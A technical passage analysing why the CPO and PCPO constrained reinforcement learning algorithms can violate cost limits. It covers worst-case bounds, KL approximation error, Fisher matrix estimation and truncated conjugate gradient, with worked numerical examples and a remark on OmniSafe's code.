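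The state-shift error can cause a constraint violation. Suppose a robot starts inside a strip and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends outside. Under the current policy, it leaves with a probability of 1% per step and returns with a probability of 20%, for a discounted cost of 9.3 at $\gamma=0.995$. An update then raises the chance of leaving to 1.5% and lowers the chance of returning to 15%. The average KL divergence is about 0.0014, well inside CPO's trust region of 0.01. The surrogate predicts a cost of 15.9, but the true cost is 17.6. With a cost limit of 16, the new policy would satisfy the surrogate constraint but violate the real one.

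The surrogate includes the robot's slower return, but weights it by the old policy's time outside (4.7%). The new policy spends 8.8% of its discounted time there. CPO's line search can't detect this kind of error because it checks the same surrogate.

### Proof of the worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues bound the state-shift error by treating every state as if it were the worst one. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest value of $|\bar A(s)|$ in any state. The error is then at most

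$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big|d^{\pi}(s)-d^{\pi_k}(s)\big|.$$

Next they limit how far the visits can shift. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ between two policies in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. At each step, a difference in action probabilities can send at most that share of runs to a different next state. Adding up the discounted effects over all later steps gives

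$$\sum_s\big|d^{\pi}(s)-d^{\pi_k}(s)\big|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big].$$

The average on the right is over the old policy's states, which are also the states over which the trust region averages the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality says that $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ for any two distributions. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the average total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Multiplying these factors together gives the worst-case bound for a policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint:

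$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Yang and colleagues prove the same bound for PCPO with the KL projection when the current policy is within its limit.

### The bound in numbers

| Experiments | $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | Largest excess the bound allows | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO paper | 0.995 | 0.01 | $5{,}629\,\epsilon$ | 0.1 to 10 |
| PCPO paper, robot tasks | 0.995 | 0.0001 | $563\,\epsilon$ | 0.1 to 10 |
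| PCPO paper, traffic tasks | 0.999 | 0.0001 | $14{,}128\,\epsilon$ | 0 |

Before cost shaping, the ant's discounted cost can't exceed 200. With a limit of 10 and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is below this maximum only if $\epsilon$ is less than about 0.034. In the inside-or-outside example $\epsilon$ is 0.23, so at $\delta=0.01$ the bound on the excess would be about 1,300, compared with an actual state-shift error of 1.7.

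The bound is so loose because the proof has to cover environments in which a robot never recovers from a different action. This accounts for one of the factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 here, but the robot in the example usually gets back inside the strip within a few steps. The proof also assigns the worst advantage, $\epsilon$, to every state whose visit frequency changes.

The bound establishes that the violation shrinks to zero with $\delta$ in any environment. It also shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* has the same $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ factor in its own bounds and notes that they loosen unless $\delta$ shrinks to match. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.995 to 0.999 would require a $\delta$ about 625 times smaller to keep the same guarantee for the same $\epsilon$.

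The $\sqrt{\delta}$ in the formula is pessimistic, because $\epsilon$ usually shrinks with the step. If the KL divergence were at most $\delta$ in every state, $\epsilon$ would be at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,A_{\max}$ and the allowed excess would be proportional to $\delta$. That would give $796A_{\max}$ for the CPO settings and about $8A_{\max}$ for PCPO's robot tasks. But the trust region caps only the average KL divergence, so the policy can change a lot in a state it rarely visits, which can make $\epsilon$ large.

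The bound is therefore a poor guide to choosing $\delta$. To guarantee an excess of at most 1 with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.995$, $\delta$ would have to be about $3\times10^{-8}$, which is about 300,000 times smaller than in the CPO experiments. The bound also can't show that an algorithm is unsafe in practice, because it doesn't measure how often anything close to the worst case occurs.

The bound doesn't cover the curvature error or any error from the conjugate gradient solver. If either error puts a step above the surrogate limit, the excess must be added to the bound, like CPO's 0.0525 in the running example. If the step also leaves the trust region, its actual KL divergence has to replace $\delta$ in the formula. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that neither its own bounds nor CPO's account for errors in estimating advantages and costs from samples.

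### Errors in the cost gradient

So far we have treated the cost gradient $b$ as exact. In practice, the program estimates it from cost advantages computed with generalised advantage estimation. A setting between 0 and 1, also written $\lambda$ but unrelated to the multiplier, controls how much weight the estimate gives to later steps. At $\lambda=1$, the estimate uses all costs recorded until the end of the run, discounted only by $\gamma$. Lower values discount later steps further and make the estimate depend more on a neural network's predictions of future cost.

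When Achiam and colleagues trained the ant and the humanoid, setting $\lambda=1$ exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. It did not cause this problem for the point-mass robot. For the harder ant and humanoid tasks, they also tried 0.5 and 0.92 and chose 0.5, although 0.92 worked nearly as well.

Overestimating the cost gradient is unsafe when the policy is already over the limit, because it makes the correction too small. In the running example, suppose the policy is 0.05 over the limit and the program's $b$ is twice too large. The first parameter should fall by 0.025, but the program lowers it by only 0.0125, which leaves the correctly linearised cost 0.025 over. If the policy were within the limit, the same error would be cautious, since the program would use only half of its slack. Noise could cause both an overestimate and a wrong direction, since random errors tend to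 lengthen an estimated vector as well as turn it. Achiam and colleagues don't say which of these effects produced their unsafe steps.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, report an error in the opposite direction. During CPO training, the cost network's predictions were consistently lower than the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the same policy. They attribute many of the violations during training to this underestimation. They argue that it arises because an algorithm that minimises noisy cost estimates favours actions whose estimates happen to be too low.

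The two findings are compatible, because one is about the level of the predicted cost and the other is about the gradient. If every prediction were too low by the same amount, the gradient would on average be unaffected, since it depends on differences between actions. The underestimate is harmful when it is larger in dangerous states than in safe ones, because the predictions then understate how much entering a dangerous state adds to the cost. Gao and colleagues are mainly concerned with this case. Shortening the step wouldn't remove this bias, because the bias changes the slope of the linearised cost.

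### Is a small step size enough?

Yang and colleagues argue that a small $\delta$ makes the linearisation accurate enough. The Taylor remainder supports this, but how small $\delta$ must be depends on $\kappa$ and on how much excess is acceptable. In the running example, $\delta$ must be at most 0.00017 to keep the curvature error below 0.001. Yang and colleagues' value meets this limit, while CPO's is 60 times too large. For a real network $\kappa$ is unknown, and neither paper estimates it.

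Linearising the cost can lead to a violation even when the real constraint set is convex, so the possible non-convexity that Yang and colleagues concede matters less here than it may seem. When a policy starts on its limit, the plane touches the boundary of the constraint set. If the set is convex, the plane never enters its interior, so a step along the plane ends either on the limit or over it. For example, the set of parameters with $2x+3y^2\le0.05$ is convex, and both algorithms step outside it. Where the boundary curves the other way, a small step along the plane ends inside the set. PCPO's proof does need convexity, but to show that the projection keeps the policy within the trust region.

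Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that projecting onto the linearised constraint may produce a policy that violates the real constraint. In the experiment that follows, they cut the number of samples to 1%, which makes the estimates of $b$ and the constraint value noisier but does not change the curvature. The experiment therefore tests sampling error and provides little evidence about linearisation error.

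They attribute the slightly higher violations in their two traffic tasks partly to the non-convex constraint set. But those tasks also differed from the robot tasks in other ways. The discount factor was 0.999, which makes the worst-case bound 25 times larger for the same $\epsilon$. Each update used 10,000 or 25,000 samples, compared with 50,000 or 100,000 for the robots. The cost limit was zero, and since the cost counts violations, no policy could have any slack. Isolating the effect of linearisation would require varying $\delta$ alone on the same task and checking whether the excess cost falls in proportion.

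## Error from the quadratic approximation of KL divergence

The worst-case bound on cost applies to a policy whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. When computing a step, CPO and PCPO limit the quadratic KL, $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, and the true divergence can be larger. This does not affect the estimate $\kappa\delta$ for the curvature error in the cost, because that estimate uses the quadratic KL.

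### Why the leading term is the Fisher matrix

Take a single state, and let

$$\rho(a)=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}-1$$

be the relative change in the probability of action $a$. Averaged over the current policy's actions, $\rho$ is zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. For small $\rho$, the divergences in the two directions expand to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_k)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\rho^2}{2}-\frac{\rho^3}{6}+\cdots\Big],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\rho^2}{2}-\frac{\rho^3}{3}+\cdots\Big],$$

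with both averages over the current policy's actions.

There is no constant term because $\rho$ is zero everywhere when the policies are identical. The linear term vanishes because $\rho$ has mean zero. This also follows from KL divergence never being negative, since the divergence is zero at the current policy, which is therefore a minimum with zero slope.

For a small parameter change, $\rho$ is approximately $\Delta^{\top}\nabla\log\pi_k(a|s)$. Substituting this into $\rho^2/2$ and averaging over states gives $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, with

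$$H=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_k(a|s)\,\nabla\log\pi_k(a|s)^{\top}\big],$$

which is the Fisher matrix. Both directions of the divergence contain the same $\rho^2/2$, so they share the same $H$.

The leading error is third order in $\Delta$. Doubling a short step quadruples the quadratic KL and multiplies the error by about eight. Since the step length grows with $\sqrt\delta$, the error grows with $\delta^{3/2}$. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.01, as in CPO, to 0.0001, as in PCPO, therefore cuts the error about 1,000-fold, and about 10-fold as a share of $\delta$.

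### A Gaussian policy

In the robot tasks, both algorithms use Gaussian policies, in which a neural network outputs the mean of each action component and the policy adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is fixed and the mean moves by $m$, the KL divergence is $m^2/2\sigma^2$. This is exactly quadratic in $m$, however large $m$ is, and swapping the old and new policies doesn't change it.

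A change in the standard deviation is different. If its logarithm changes by $u$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_k)=-u+\frac{e^{2u}-1}{2}=u^2+\tfrac23u^3+\cdots,$$

while the quadratic KL is $u^2$. Swapping the two policies has the same effect as replacing $u$ with $-u$, so it reverses the sign of the third-order error.

| $u$ | Standard deviation | Quadratic KL | KL of new from old (CPO) | KL of old from new (TRPO) |
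|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% wider | 0.25 | 0.359 | 0.184 |
| 0.1 | 11% wider | 0.0100 | 0.0107 | 0.0094 |
| −0.1 | 10% narrower | 0.0100 | 0.0094 | 0.0107 |
| −0.5 | 39% narrower | 0.25 | 0.184 | 0.359 |

CPO's KL divergence averages over the new policy's actions, and a wider policy more often picks actions that were rare under the old one. A step that widens the policy can therefore leave the trust region even though its quadratic KL is within $\delta$, while a step that narrows the policy has a true KL below the quadratic estimate. TRPO's divergence averages over the old policy's actions, so it penalises narrowing more heavily than widening.

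The excess for one action component is about 7% of $\delta$ at $\delta=0.01$ and about 0.7% at $\delta=0.0001$. The excess is smaller when several components share the change. The ant has eight components, and if all of them widen equally at $\delta=0.01$, the total KL is 0.0102.

In the two-parameter example, suppose the first parameter shifts the mean by two standard deviations per unit and the second raises the log standard deviation by $1/\sqrt2$ per unit, which gives the same $H$ as before. CPO's step of $(0.025,\,0.132)$ then has a true KL of 0.0106 and ends just outside the trust region. PCPO's step of $(0.025,\,0.1)$ has a true KL of 0.0065 and ends well inside, because it was already short of the boundary under the quadratic approximation.

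### Does the direction matter?

*SB-TRPO* uses TRPO's direction of the KL divergence even when it restates CPO's update. This doesn't change the computed step, because $H$ is the same for both directions. The direction matters only when a program checks the true divergence.

The worst-case cost bound holds with either direction of the KL divergence. Its proof uses the divergence only to limit the total variation distance, which is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality applies in both directions. If only the standard deviations change, and they all increase or all decrease, one of the two divergences is always below the quadratic KL. The step then meets the bound's KL condition even if it violates CPO's version of the trust region.

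The error reverses exactly because Schulman and colleagues used the logarithm of the standard deviation as the parameter. If the parameter were the standard deviation itself, increasing it by 10% would give a quadratic KL of 0.01, while the true KL would be 0.0097 in one direction and 0.0085 in the other, both below the approximation.

### The curvature of the network

Although the KL divergence is quadratic in the mean when $\sigma$ is fixed, the mean is a curved function of the network's weights. Schulman and colleagues show why this curvature doesn't appear in $H$. Differentiating the KL divergence twice with respect to the weights gives two terms. One contains the first derivatives of the network's outputs. The other contains their second derivatives, multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence with respect to the outputs, which is zero at the current policy. This leaves

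$$H=\mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}MJ\big],$$

where $J$ holds the outputs' first derivatives with respect to the weights and $M$ is the Fisher matrix with respect to the outputs.

The curvature of the mean as a function of the policy parameters first affects the KL at third order. Suppose a step changes the mean of a Gaussian policy with fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ by $m_1+m_2$, where $m_1$ is the first-order change and $m_2$ the second-order change. The true KL is $(m_1+m_2)^2/2\sigma^2$ and the quadratic KL is $m_1^2/2\sigma^2$, so the leading error is $m_1m_2/\sigma^2$.

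For example, take a network with two weights whose output is their product, $w_1w_2$, and let $\sigma=1$. Both weights start at 1. Raising each by 0.0707 gives a quadratic KL of 0.01 and a true KL of 0.0107. Lowering each by the same amount gives the same quadratic KL but a true KL of 0.0093. The true KL is the same in both directions here, so raising the weights exceeds $\delta$ whichever direction is used. But the worst-case cost bound grows only with the square root of the divergence, so a 7% excess raises it by about 3.5%, which is negligible compared with how loose the bound already is.

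### PCPO's proof and the symmetry assumption

PCPO's cost bound requires the projected policy to stay inside the trust region. Yang and colleagues prove this for a current policy within its cost limit, using an inequality for projections onto convex sets. If $\pi_{k+1/2}$ is the policy after the reward step, the inequality gives

$$\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1/2})\ \ge\ \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1})+\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_{k+1/2}).$$

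The projection therefore can't increase the divergence measured from the current policy. But PCPO's trust region, like CPO's, has the current policy as the second argument of the KL divergence, so the proof has to swap the arguments once before using the inequality and once after. Yang and colleagues justify this by noting that the KL divergence becomes symmetric as the two policies approach each other.

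The two directions of the KL divergence are not exactly interchangeable. If the reward step narrows a one-dimensional Gaussian until CPO's divergence equals 0.01, the reverse divergence is about 0.0115, which is 15% larger. At $\delta=0.0001$, the difference falls to 1.3%.

The cost bound does not need either swap. If the first stage used TRPO's trust region, $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1/2})\le\delta$, the inequality would directly imply $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1})\le\delta$, and Pinsker's inequality would then give the same cost bound. The symmetry assumption is therefore the proof's least serious weakness, since the proof would still need a convex constraint set and exact solutions to both stages.

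Yang and colleagues make a similar approximation for policies over the limit, where the projection can move the policy further than $\delta$. They drop a term because one of its factors is nearly zero when $\delta$ is small. However, the term is a product of two small changes, so it could be as large as the terms they keep. Dropping it is better justified when the reward step would raise the cost, because under the quadratic approximation the part of the step that reduces cost is then perpendicular to the rest, as measured by $H$, and the term is zero.

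### Large changes in rare states

Because the trust region caps only the average divergence, the error can be much larger when the change is concentrated in rarely visited states. In the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, the standard deviations were separate parameters shared across all states. In the PCPO experiments, the network output both the mean and the variance, so the policy could become much wider in one state than in another.

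Suppose the policy spends 1% of its discounted time in one region, and an update multiplies its standard deviation there by 2.7 ($u=1$) and changes nothing elsewhere. The quadratic approximation gives an average KL of 0.01. The true average KL is 0.022 in the direction CPO uses and 0.0057 in the direction TRPO uses, a nearly fourfold difference. The third-order approximation is no longer useful for a change this large.

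With $\delta=0.0001$, the same region could change by only $u=0.1$, and the error would be about 7%. A change of $u=1$ would have to occur in states that make up one step in 10,000, or about five samples in a batch of 50,000 steps. PCPO's small $\delta$ therefore makes the symmetry assumption reasonable in all but the rarest states.

### Reusing the old Fisher matrix

PCPO's second stage looks for the policy closest to $\pi_{k+1/2}$, so the natural quadratic approximation would use the Fisher matrix at that policy. Yang and colleagues reuse the matrix from $\pi_k$ because the step is small, and this reasoning holds well for a Gaussian policy. The Fisher matrix with respect to the mean is $1/\sigma^2$. If one component's width changes equally in every state, $\delta=0.0001$ allows its log standard deviation to increase by at most $u=0.01$, which reduces $1/\sigma^2$ by 2%. At $\delta=0.01$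 the reduction could be 18%. The Fisher matrix with respect to the log standard deviation is always 2, so reusing it causes no error.

Reusing the matrix also can't put the step above the linearised cost limit, because the projection removes exactly the excess cost whichever positive-definite matrix it uses. The choice of matrix affects the direction of the policy's move to the plane, and therefore how much reward is lost.

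One argument for keeping the old matrix is that the KL projection's guarantee of staying inside the quadratic trust region depends on using the same $H$ in both stages. Reusing it becomes harmful when the reward step changes the network so much that the old matrix no longer describes distances around $\pi_{k+1/2}$. This is more likely when $\delta$ is larger, or when the step follows a direction in which the weights can move far while the KL stays small.

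### Estimating the Fisher matrix from samples

So far we have assumed that $H$ is exact, but a program has to estimate it from the states in its batch. One way is to average the outer products of the gradients of $\log\pi_k$ at the recorded actions. Schulman and colleagues instead differentiate the KL divergence analytically at each recorded state. This averages over every action the policy could take there, which removes the noise from sampling actions.

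The analytic method gives the correct value of 2 for the log standard deviation of a Gaussian from any sample. The average of gradient products also tends to 2, but its typical error is 17% with 500 independent samples and 1.7% with 50,000. In the experiments, though, both methods improved the policy at a similar rate.

Neither method removes the sampling error that comes from seeing only some states. To save time, Schulman and colleagues suggest computing $H$ on 10% of the batch, which would make this error about three times larger if the samples were independent. They argue that the final step shouldn't suffer much, because $H$ acts only as a measure of distance.

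This argument partly carries over to a cost limit. The constraint $c+b^{\top}\Delta\le0$ doesn't contain $H$, so both algorithms still satisfy it exactly with a wrong $H$, provided they solve the linear systems accurately. But the wrong $H$ changes the length of the step, which affects the other errors.

In the two-parameter example, suppose the program estimates the second diagonal entry of $H$ as 0.25 instead of 1. PCPO's step becomes $(0.025,\,0.253)$. Its linearised cost still equals the limit, but its quadratic KL with the correct $H$ is 0.033, more than three times $\delta$. With the earlier curved cost $2x+3y^2$, the policy ends 0.192 over the limit instead of 0.03. With an estimate of 4, the policy would end 0.003 over the limit, but the predicted reward gain would fall from 0.15 to 0.082.

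Measured by cumulative violations, the $L^2$ projection had an advantage on cost in every task except the two with the point-mass robot. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that $H$ is hard to estimate for larger problems. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't separate sampling error from error in solving for $H^{-1}b$. Only the error in solving can directly put the step above the linearised limit.

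### A nearly singular Fisher matrix

Estimating $H$ from few samples can also make it singular, although it is assumed to be positive definite. This was almost unavoidable in the point-mass tasks when Yang and colleagues cut the batch to 500 samples. A network with nine inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and a mean and variance for each of two action components has 2,852 parameters, so $H$ needs a rank of 2,852 to be invertible. Each state adds at most four to the rank, so 500 states give at most 2,000. PCPO still met its constraints quickly in that experiment.

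An exactly singular $H$ is less of a problem than the assumption suggests. If a parameter change has no first-order effect on any action probability, it has none on the surrogate reward or cost either. The gradients $g$ and $b$ have no component in that direction, so there is no reason to move along it. This also holds for the estimates if the program computes $g$, $b$ and $H$ from the same states. If it computes $H$ from only 10% of them, the gradients may have components in directions where the estimated $H$ does not limit the step.

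Directions in which $H$ is nearly singular are more dangerous. If $H$ has an eigenvalue $h$ in some direction, the component of $g$ there can be as large as a constant multiple of $\sqrt h$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ divides this component by $h$, so the result can grow as $1/\sqrt h$. With $h=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$, the quadratic trust region extends 14 units in that direction. At that distance, the neglected terms can be much larger than the quadratic one. *SB-TRPO* describes the exact solution as "numerically fragile" when $H$ is large or ill-conditioned.

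The quadratic KL can be zero even when the policy has changed, as in the network with output $w_1w_2$. If both weights start at 1, raising one by $x$ and lowering the other by $x$ changes the output by $-x^2$. The quadratic KL is zero for any $x$, but the true KL is $x^4/2$. At $x=1$, the true KL is 0.5, which is 50 times CPO's $\delta$.

A common remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $H$. The experiments in *SB-TRPO* use damping of 0.1 for CPO and PCPO and 0.02 for the paper's own method. In the two-weight network, with $\delta=0.01$, damping of 0.1 limits $x$ to 0.32, where the true KL is 0.005. Damping of 0.02 allows $x=0.71$, where the true KL is 0.125, so a small amount of damping may not keep the true KL below $\delta$.

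Damping shortens steps in every direction where $H$ is small, including those where the quadratic KL was accurate. It also makes the KL projection more like the $L^2$ projection, because the identity matrix contributes more to the distance. However, it makes the linear systems easier for conjugate gradient to solve.

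## Error from stopping conjugate gradient early

CPO and PCPO build their steps from $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, and the worked examples so far have used exact values for both. Implementations usually stop conjugate gradient after about ten iterations, as TRPO does. In TRPO an inaccurate solution only loses some reward, but with a cost limit it can also make a step exceed the linearised limit.

### Multiplying by H without storing it

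Ten iterations of conjugate gradient take ten multiplications by $H$. Building $H$ column by column would take one multiplication per parameter, or 33,500 for the network that Schulman and colleagues trained to play Atari games.

A Fisher-vector product computes $Hv$ for a given vector $v$ without $H$ itself. The code in OmniSafe (2023) starts from the average KL divergence between the current policy and a frozen copy of it, and differentiates this with respect to the parameters. This gradient is zero at the current policy, but it would change if the parameters changed, and $H$ is its rate of change. The code takes the dot product of the gradient with $v$, which gives a single number, and differentiates again:

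$$Hv=\nabla_\theta\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)^{\top}v\Big].$$

Each product takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The technique comes from a 1994 paper by Pearlmutter, according to metarl, another reinforcement learning library. If the program uses one recorded state in ten, ten products take about as much computation as one product on the full batch. Schulman and colleagues say that conjugate gradient and the line search together take only slightly more computation than the gradient.

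### The iteration

To solve $Hx=v$, the program starts from $x=0$. It keeps a residual $e=v-Hx$, which is zero once $x$ is correct, and a search direction $w$. Both start out equal to $v$. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute $Hw$ with one Fisher-vector product.
2. Set $\alpha=e^{\top}e\,/\,w^{\top}Hw$, which is the best distance to move along $w$.
3. Replace $x$ with $x+\alpha w$ and $e$ with $e-\alpha Hw$.
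4. Divide the new $e^{\top}e$ by the old one to get $\beta$, and replace $w$ with $e+\beta w$.

The fourth step makes each new direction conjugate to all the earlier ones, so $w_i^{\top}Hw_j=0$ for any two directions. Moving along a new direction therefore never undoes earlier progress.

In the running example, solving for $H^{-1}g$ starts with $w=(2,1)$ and $Hw=(8,1)$. This gives $\alpha=5/17$ and $x=(0.588,\,0.294)$ after one iteration. The exact answer is $(0.5,\,1)$, so the second entry is less than a third of its correct value. A second iteration gives the exact answer. Solving for $H^{-1}b$ takes one iteration, because $b$ lies along an axis of the ellipse.

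In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient reaches the exact solution in at most as many iterations as $H$ has distinct eigenvalues. For a network with thousands of parameters, $H$ can have thousands of distinct eigenvalues, so ten iterations are usually too few to reach that solution.

### How fast the error shrinks

The speed depends on the condition number $\kappa_H$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $H$ to the smallest. (It is unrelated to the $\kappa$ that measured the curvature of the cost.) Let $x^*$ be the exact solution and $\tau$ the relative error, with distances measured by $H$:

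$$\tau^2=\frac{(x-x^*)^{\top}H(x-x^*)}{x^{*\top}Hx^*}.$$

After $k$ iterations,

$$\tau\le 2\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_H}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa_H}+1}\right)^{k}.$$

| $\kappa_H$ | Bound after 10 iterations | Bound after 20 iterations | Iterations to guarantee 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.036 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1.64 | 1.34 | 265 |

The relative error is 1 at the starting point $x=0$ and never grows, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. For $\kappa_H=10{,}000$, the bound is still above 1 after 20 iterations. The actual error can be much smaller, because the bound uses only the two extreme eigenvalues. If most of the eigenvalues are in a few tight clusters, ten iterations may be enough. Some later methods, such as *KFCPO* (2025), instead use a Kronecker-factored approximation of the curvature, which takes little compute to invert.

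### Damping

Replacing $H$ with the damped matrix $H+\mu I$ raises every eigenvalue by $\mu$, which lowers the condition number. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is 10. With $\mu=0.1$, as in *SB-TRPO*, the condition number is at most 101, and the bound after ten iterations is 0.27. With metarl's default of 0.00001, the condition number could be as high as a million, and the bound would be 1.96.

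OmniSafe adds $\mu v$ to every Fisher-vector product, including the one that sets the step length, so the TRPO step satisfies

$$\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta=\delta-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

In the running example, damping with $\mu=0.1$ changes the TRPO step from $(0.05,\,0.1)$ to $(0.050,\,0.094)$. The quadratic KL falls from 0.01 to 0.0094 and the predicted reward gain from 0.2 to 0.194. Damping changes the step much more where $H$ is small. If the second diagonal entry of $H$ were 0.01 instead of 1, the same damping would cut the movement along the second parameter from 1.41 to 0.41, and the step would use only 18% of the allowed KL.

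Like any other error in $H$, damping does not by itself move the step off the plane if the program solves both systems accurately.

### What a truncated solution does to the step

The following derivation does not come from the CPO or PCPO papers. It assumes the solver starts from zero and uses exact arithmetic.

After each iteration, conjugate gradient has found the $x$ that minimises $\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx-v^{\top}x$ over all combinations of the directions it has tried. Multiples of $x$ are among those combinations, so stretching or shrinking $x$ can't improve it. Setting the derivative with respect to the scale of $x$ to zero gives

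$$x^{\top}Hx=v^{\top}x.$$

At this $x$ the minimised quantity equals $-\tfrac12v^{\top}x$. The exact solution has the lowest possible value, $-\tfrac12v^{\top}H^{-1}v$, so

$$v^{\top}x\le v^{\top}H^{-1}v.$$

For the TRPO step, $v=g$ and the program's estimate of $q$ is too small. The program computes $x^{\top}Hx$ with one more product and scales $x$ so that the quadratic KL equals $\delta$, which works however inaccurate $x$ is. The predicted gain is then $\sqrt{2\delta\,g^{\top}x}$, which is $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$ times the exact step's $\sqrt{2\delta q}$. A relative error $\tau$ of 10% loses only 0.5% of the gain, and an error of 27% loses 3.7%. This may be why Schulman and colleagues saw no benefit from more than ten iterations. In the running example, $\tau$ is 51% after one iteration, and the predicted gain is 0.171 instead of 0.2.

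CPO's recovery step behaves in the same way. It uses the full trust region but lowers the cost by less than it could.

Underestimating $s$ also affects the test of whether the plane meets the trust region, which compares $c^2/s$ with $2\delta$. In the variation with $b=(1,1)$, the true $s$ is 1.25, but one iteration estimates $H^{-1}b$ as $p=(0.4,\,0.4)$, which gives $s=b^{\top}p=0.8$. The trust region allows the linearised cost to fall by 0.158, so a policy 0.14 over its limit could return to it in one step. The program would instead calculate a maximum fall of 0.126, declare the update infeasible and take a recovery step that leaves the policy 0.014 over the limit.

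The same mistake is more dangerous when the policy is under its limit. With 0.14 of slack, the program would classify the whole trust region as safe and take the TRPO step without the cost constraint. If the reward gradient were $(0.25,\,1)$, a TRPO step computed with one conjugate gradient iteration would raise the linearised cost by 0.158, which is 0.018 more than the slack. A program can avoid this by computing the TRPO step first and checking its linearised cost directly.

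### Two values for the cross term

The remaining quantity is $r=g^{\top}H^{-1}b$. With exact solutions, a program can calculate it from either vector:

$$b^{\top}(H^{-1}g)=g^{\top}(H^{-1}b).$$

The values $b^{\top}x$ and $g^{\top}p$ usually differ when $x\approx H^{-1}g$ and $p\approx H^{-1}b$ are truncated solutions. The step lengths in conjugate gradient depend on the right-hand side, so ten iterations for $g$ and ten for $b$ apply different approximations of $H^{-1}$.

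When the cost constraint binds, CPO's step is $\Delta=(x-\nu p)/\lambda$ with $\nu=(r+\lambda c)/s$. Using $s=b^{\top}p$, the linearised cost relative to the limit is

$$c+b^{\top}\Delta=\frac{b^{\top}x-r}{\lambda}.$$

If the program computes $r$ from the reward solve, as $b^{\top}x$, the step meets the linearised limit exactly, however inaccurate the two solutions are. If it computes $r$ from the cost solve, as $g^{\top}p$, the step misses the limit by the difference between $b^{\top}x$ and $g^{\top}p$, divided by $\lambda$. The same holds for PCPO with the KL projection, with $\sqrt{2\delta/q}$ in place of $1/\lambda$.

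In the running example, suppose the program runs one conjugate gradient iteration for each vector. The cost solve is exact, so it gives the correct value, $r=1$. The reward solve gives $r=1.18$, which is wrong but consistent with the $x$ used in the step.

| Step | Source of $r$ | $\Delta$ | Predicted reward gain | Linearised cost minus limit | Quadratic KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Cost solve | (0.042, 0.057) | 0.141 | +0.034 | 0.0051 |
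| CPO | Reward solve | (0.025, 0.132) | 0.182 | 0 | 0.01 |
| PCPO, KL | Cost solve | (0.035, 0.034) | 0.105 | +0.021 | 0.0031 |
| PCPO, KL | Reward solve | (0.025, 0.034) | 0.084 | 0 | 0.0018 |

With $r$ from the cost solve, CPO's step raises the linearised cost by 0.084, exceeding the slack of 0.05. This more accurate value of $r$ causes the violation because the formula then removes the cost of the exact reward direction, while the step follows a different direction.

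With $r$ from the reward solve, CPO recovers its exact step because there are only two parameters, so only two points lie on both the plane and the edge of the ellipse. With more parameters, the step would still meet the linearised limit but would usually gain less reward. Its quadratic KL could also differ from $\delta$, because the KL depends on $x^{\top}Hp$, which equals $b^{\top}x$ only if $p$ is exact.

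The mismatch can also make a step too cautious. In the variation with $b=(1,1)$ and $c=0$, one iteration for each vector gives $b^{\top}x=0.88$ and $g^{\top}p=1.2$. PCPO with the cost solve's value then ends 0.037 below the limit, and the predicted reward falls. CPO can't compute a step in this case, because its formula for $\lambda$ takes the square root of $q-r^2/s$, which is $1.47-1.8=-0.33$.

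A number of iterations that suits TRPO may be too small for a method with a cost limit, because the loss of reward grows with the square of $\tau$, while the mismatch in $r$ can grow in proportion to $\tau$. If both solutions have a relative error of 10%, PCPO's reward step loses 0.5% of its predicted gain, but the linearised cost could miss the limit by up to a fifth of the largest change the trust region allows, or 0.028 in the running example.

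Comparing $b^{\top}x$ with $g^{\top}p$ also checks the solver with almost no extra computation. A large difference means that at least one of the solutions is inaccurate, but either or both can still be inaccurate when the difference is small.

### What the OmniSafe code computes

The CPO and PCPO code in OmniSafe (2023) takes $q$ from the reward solve, and both $r$ and $s$ from the cost solve. With this value of $r$, a truncated solution can push the step off the linearised limit. Computing $r$ as $b^{\top}x$ instead of $g^{\top}p$ would be a one-line change.

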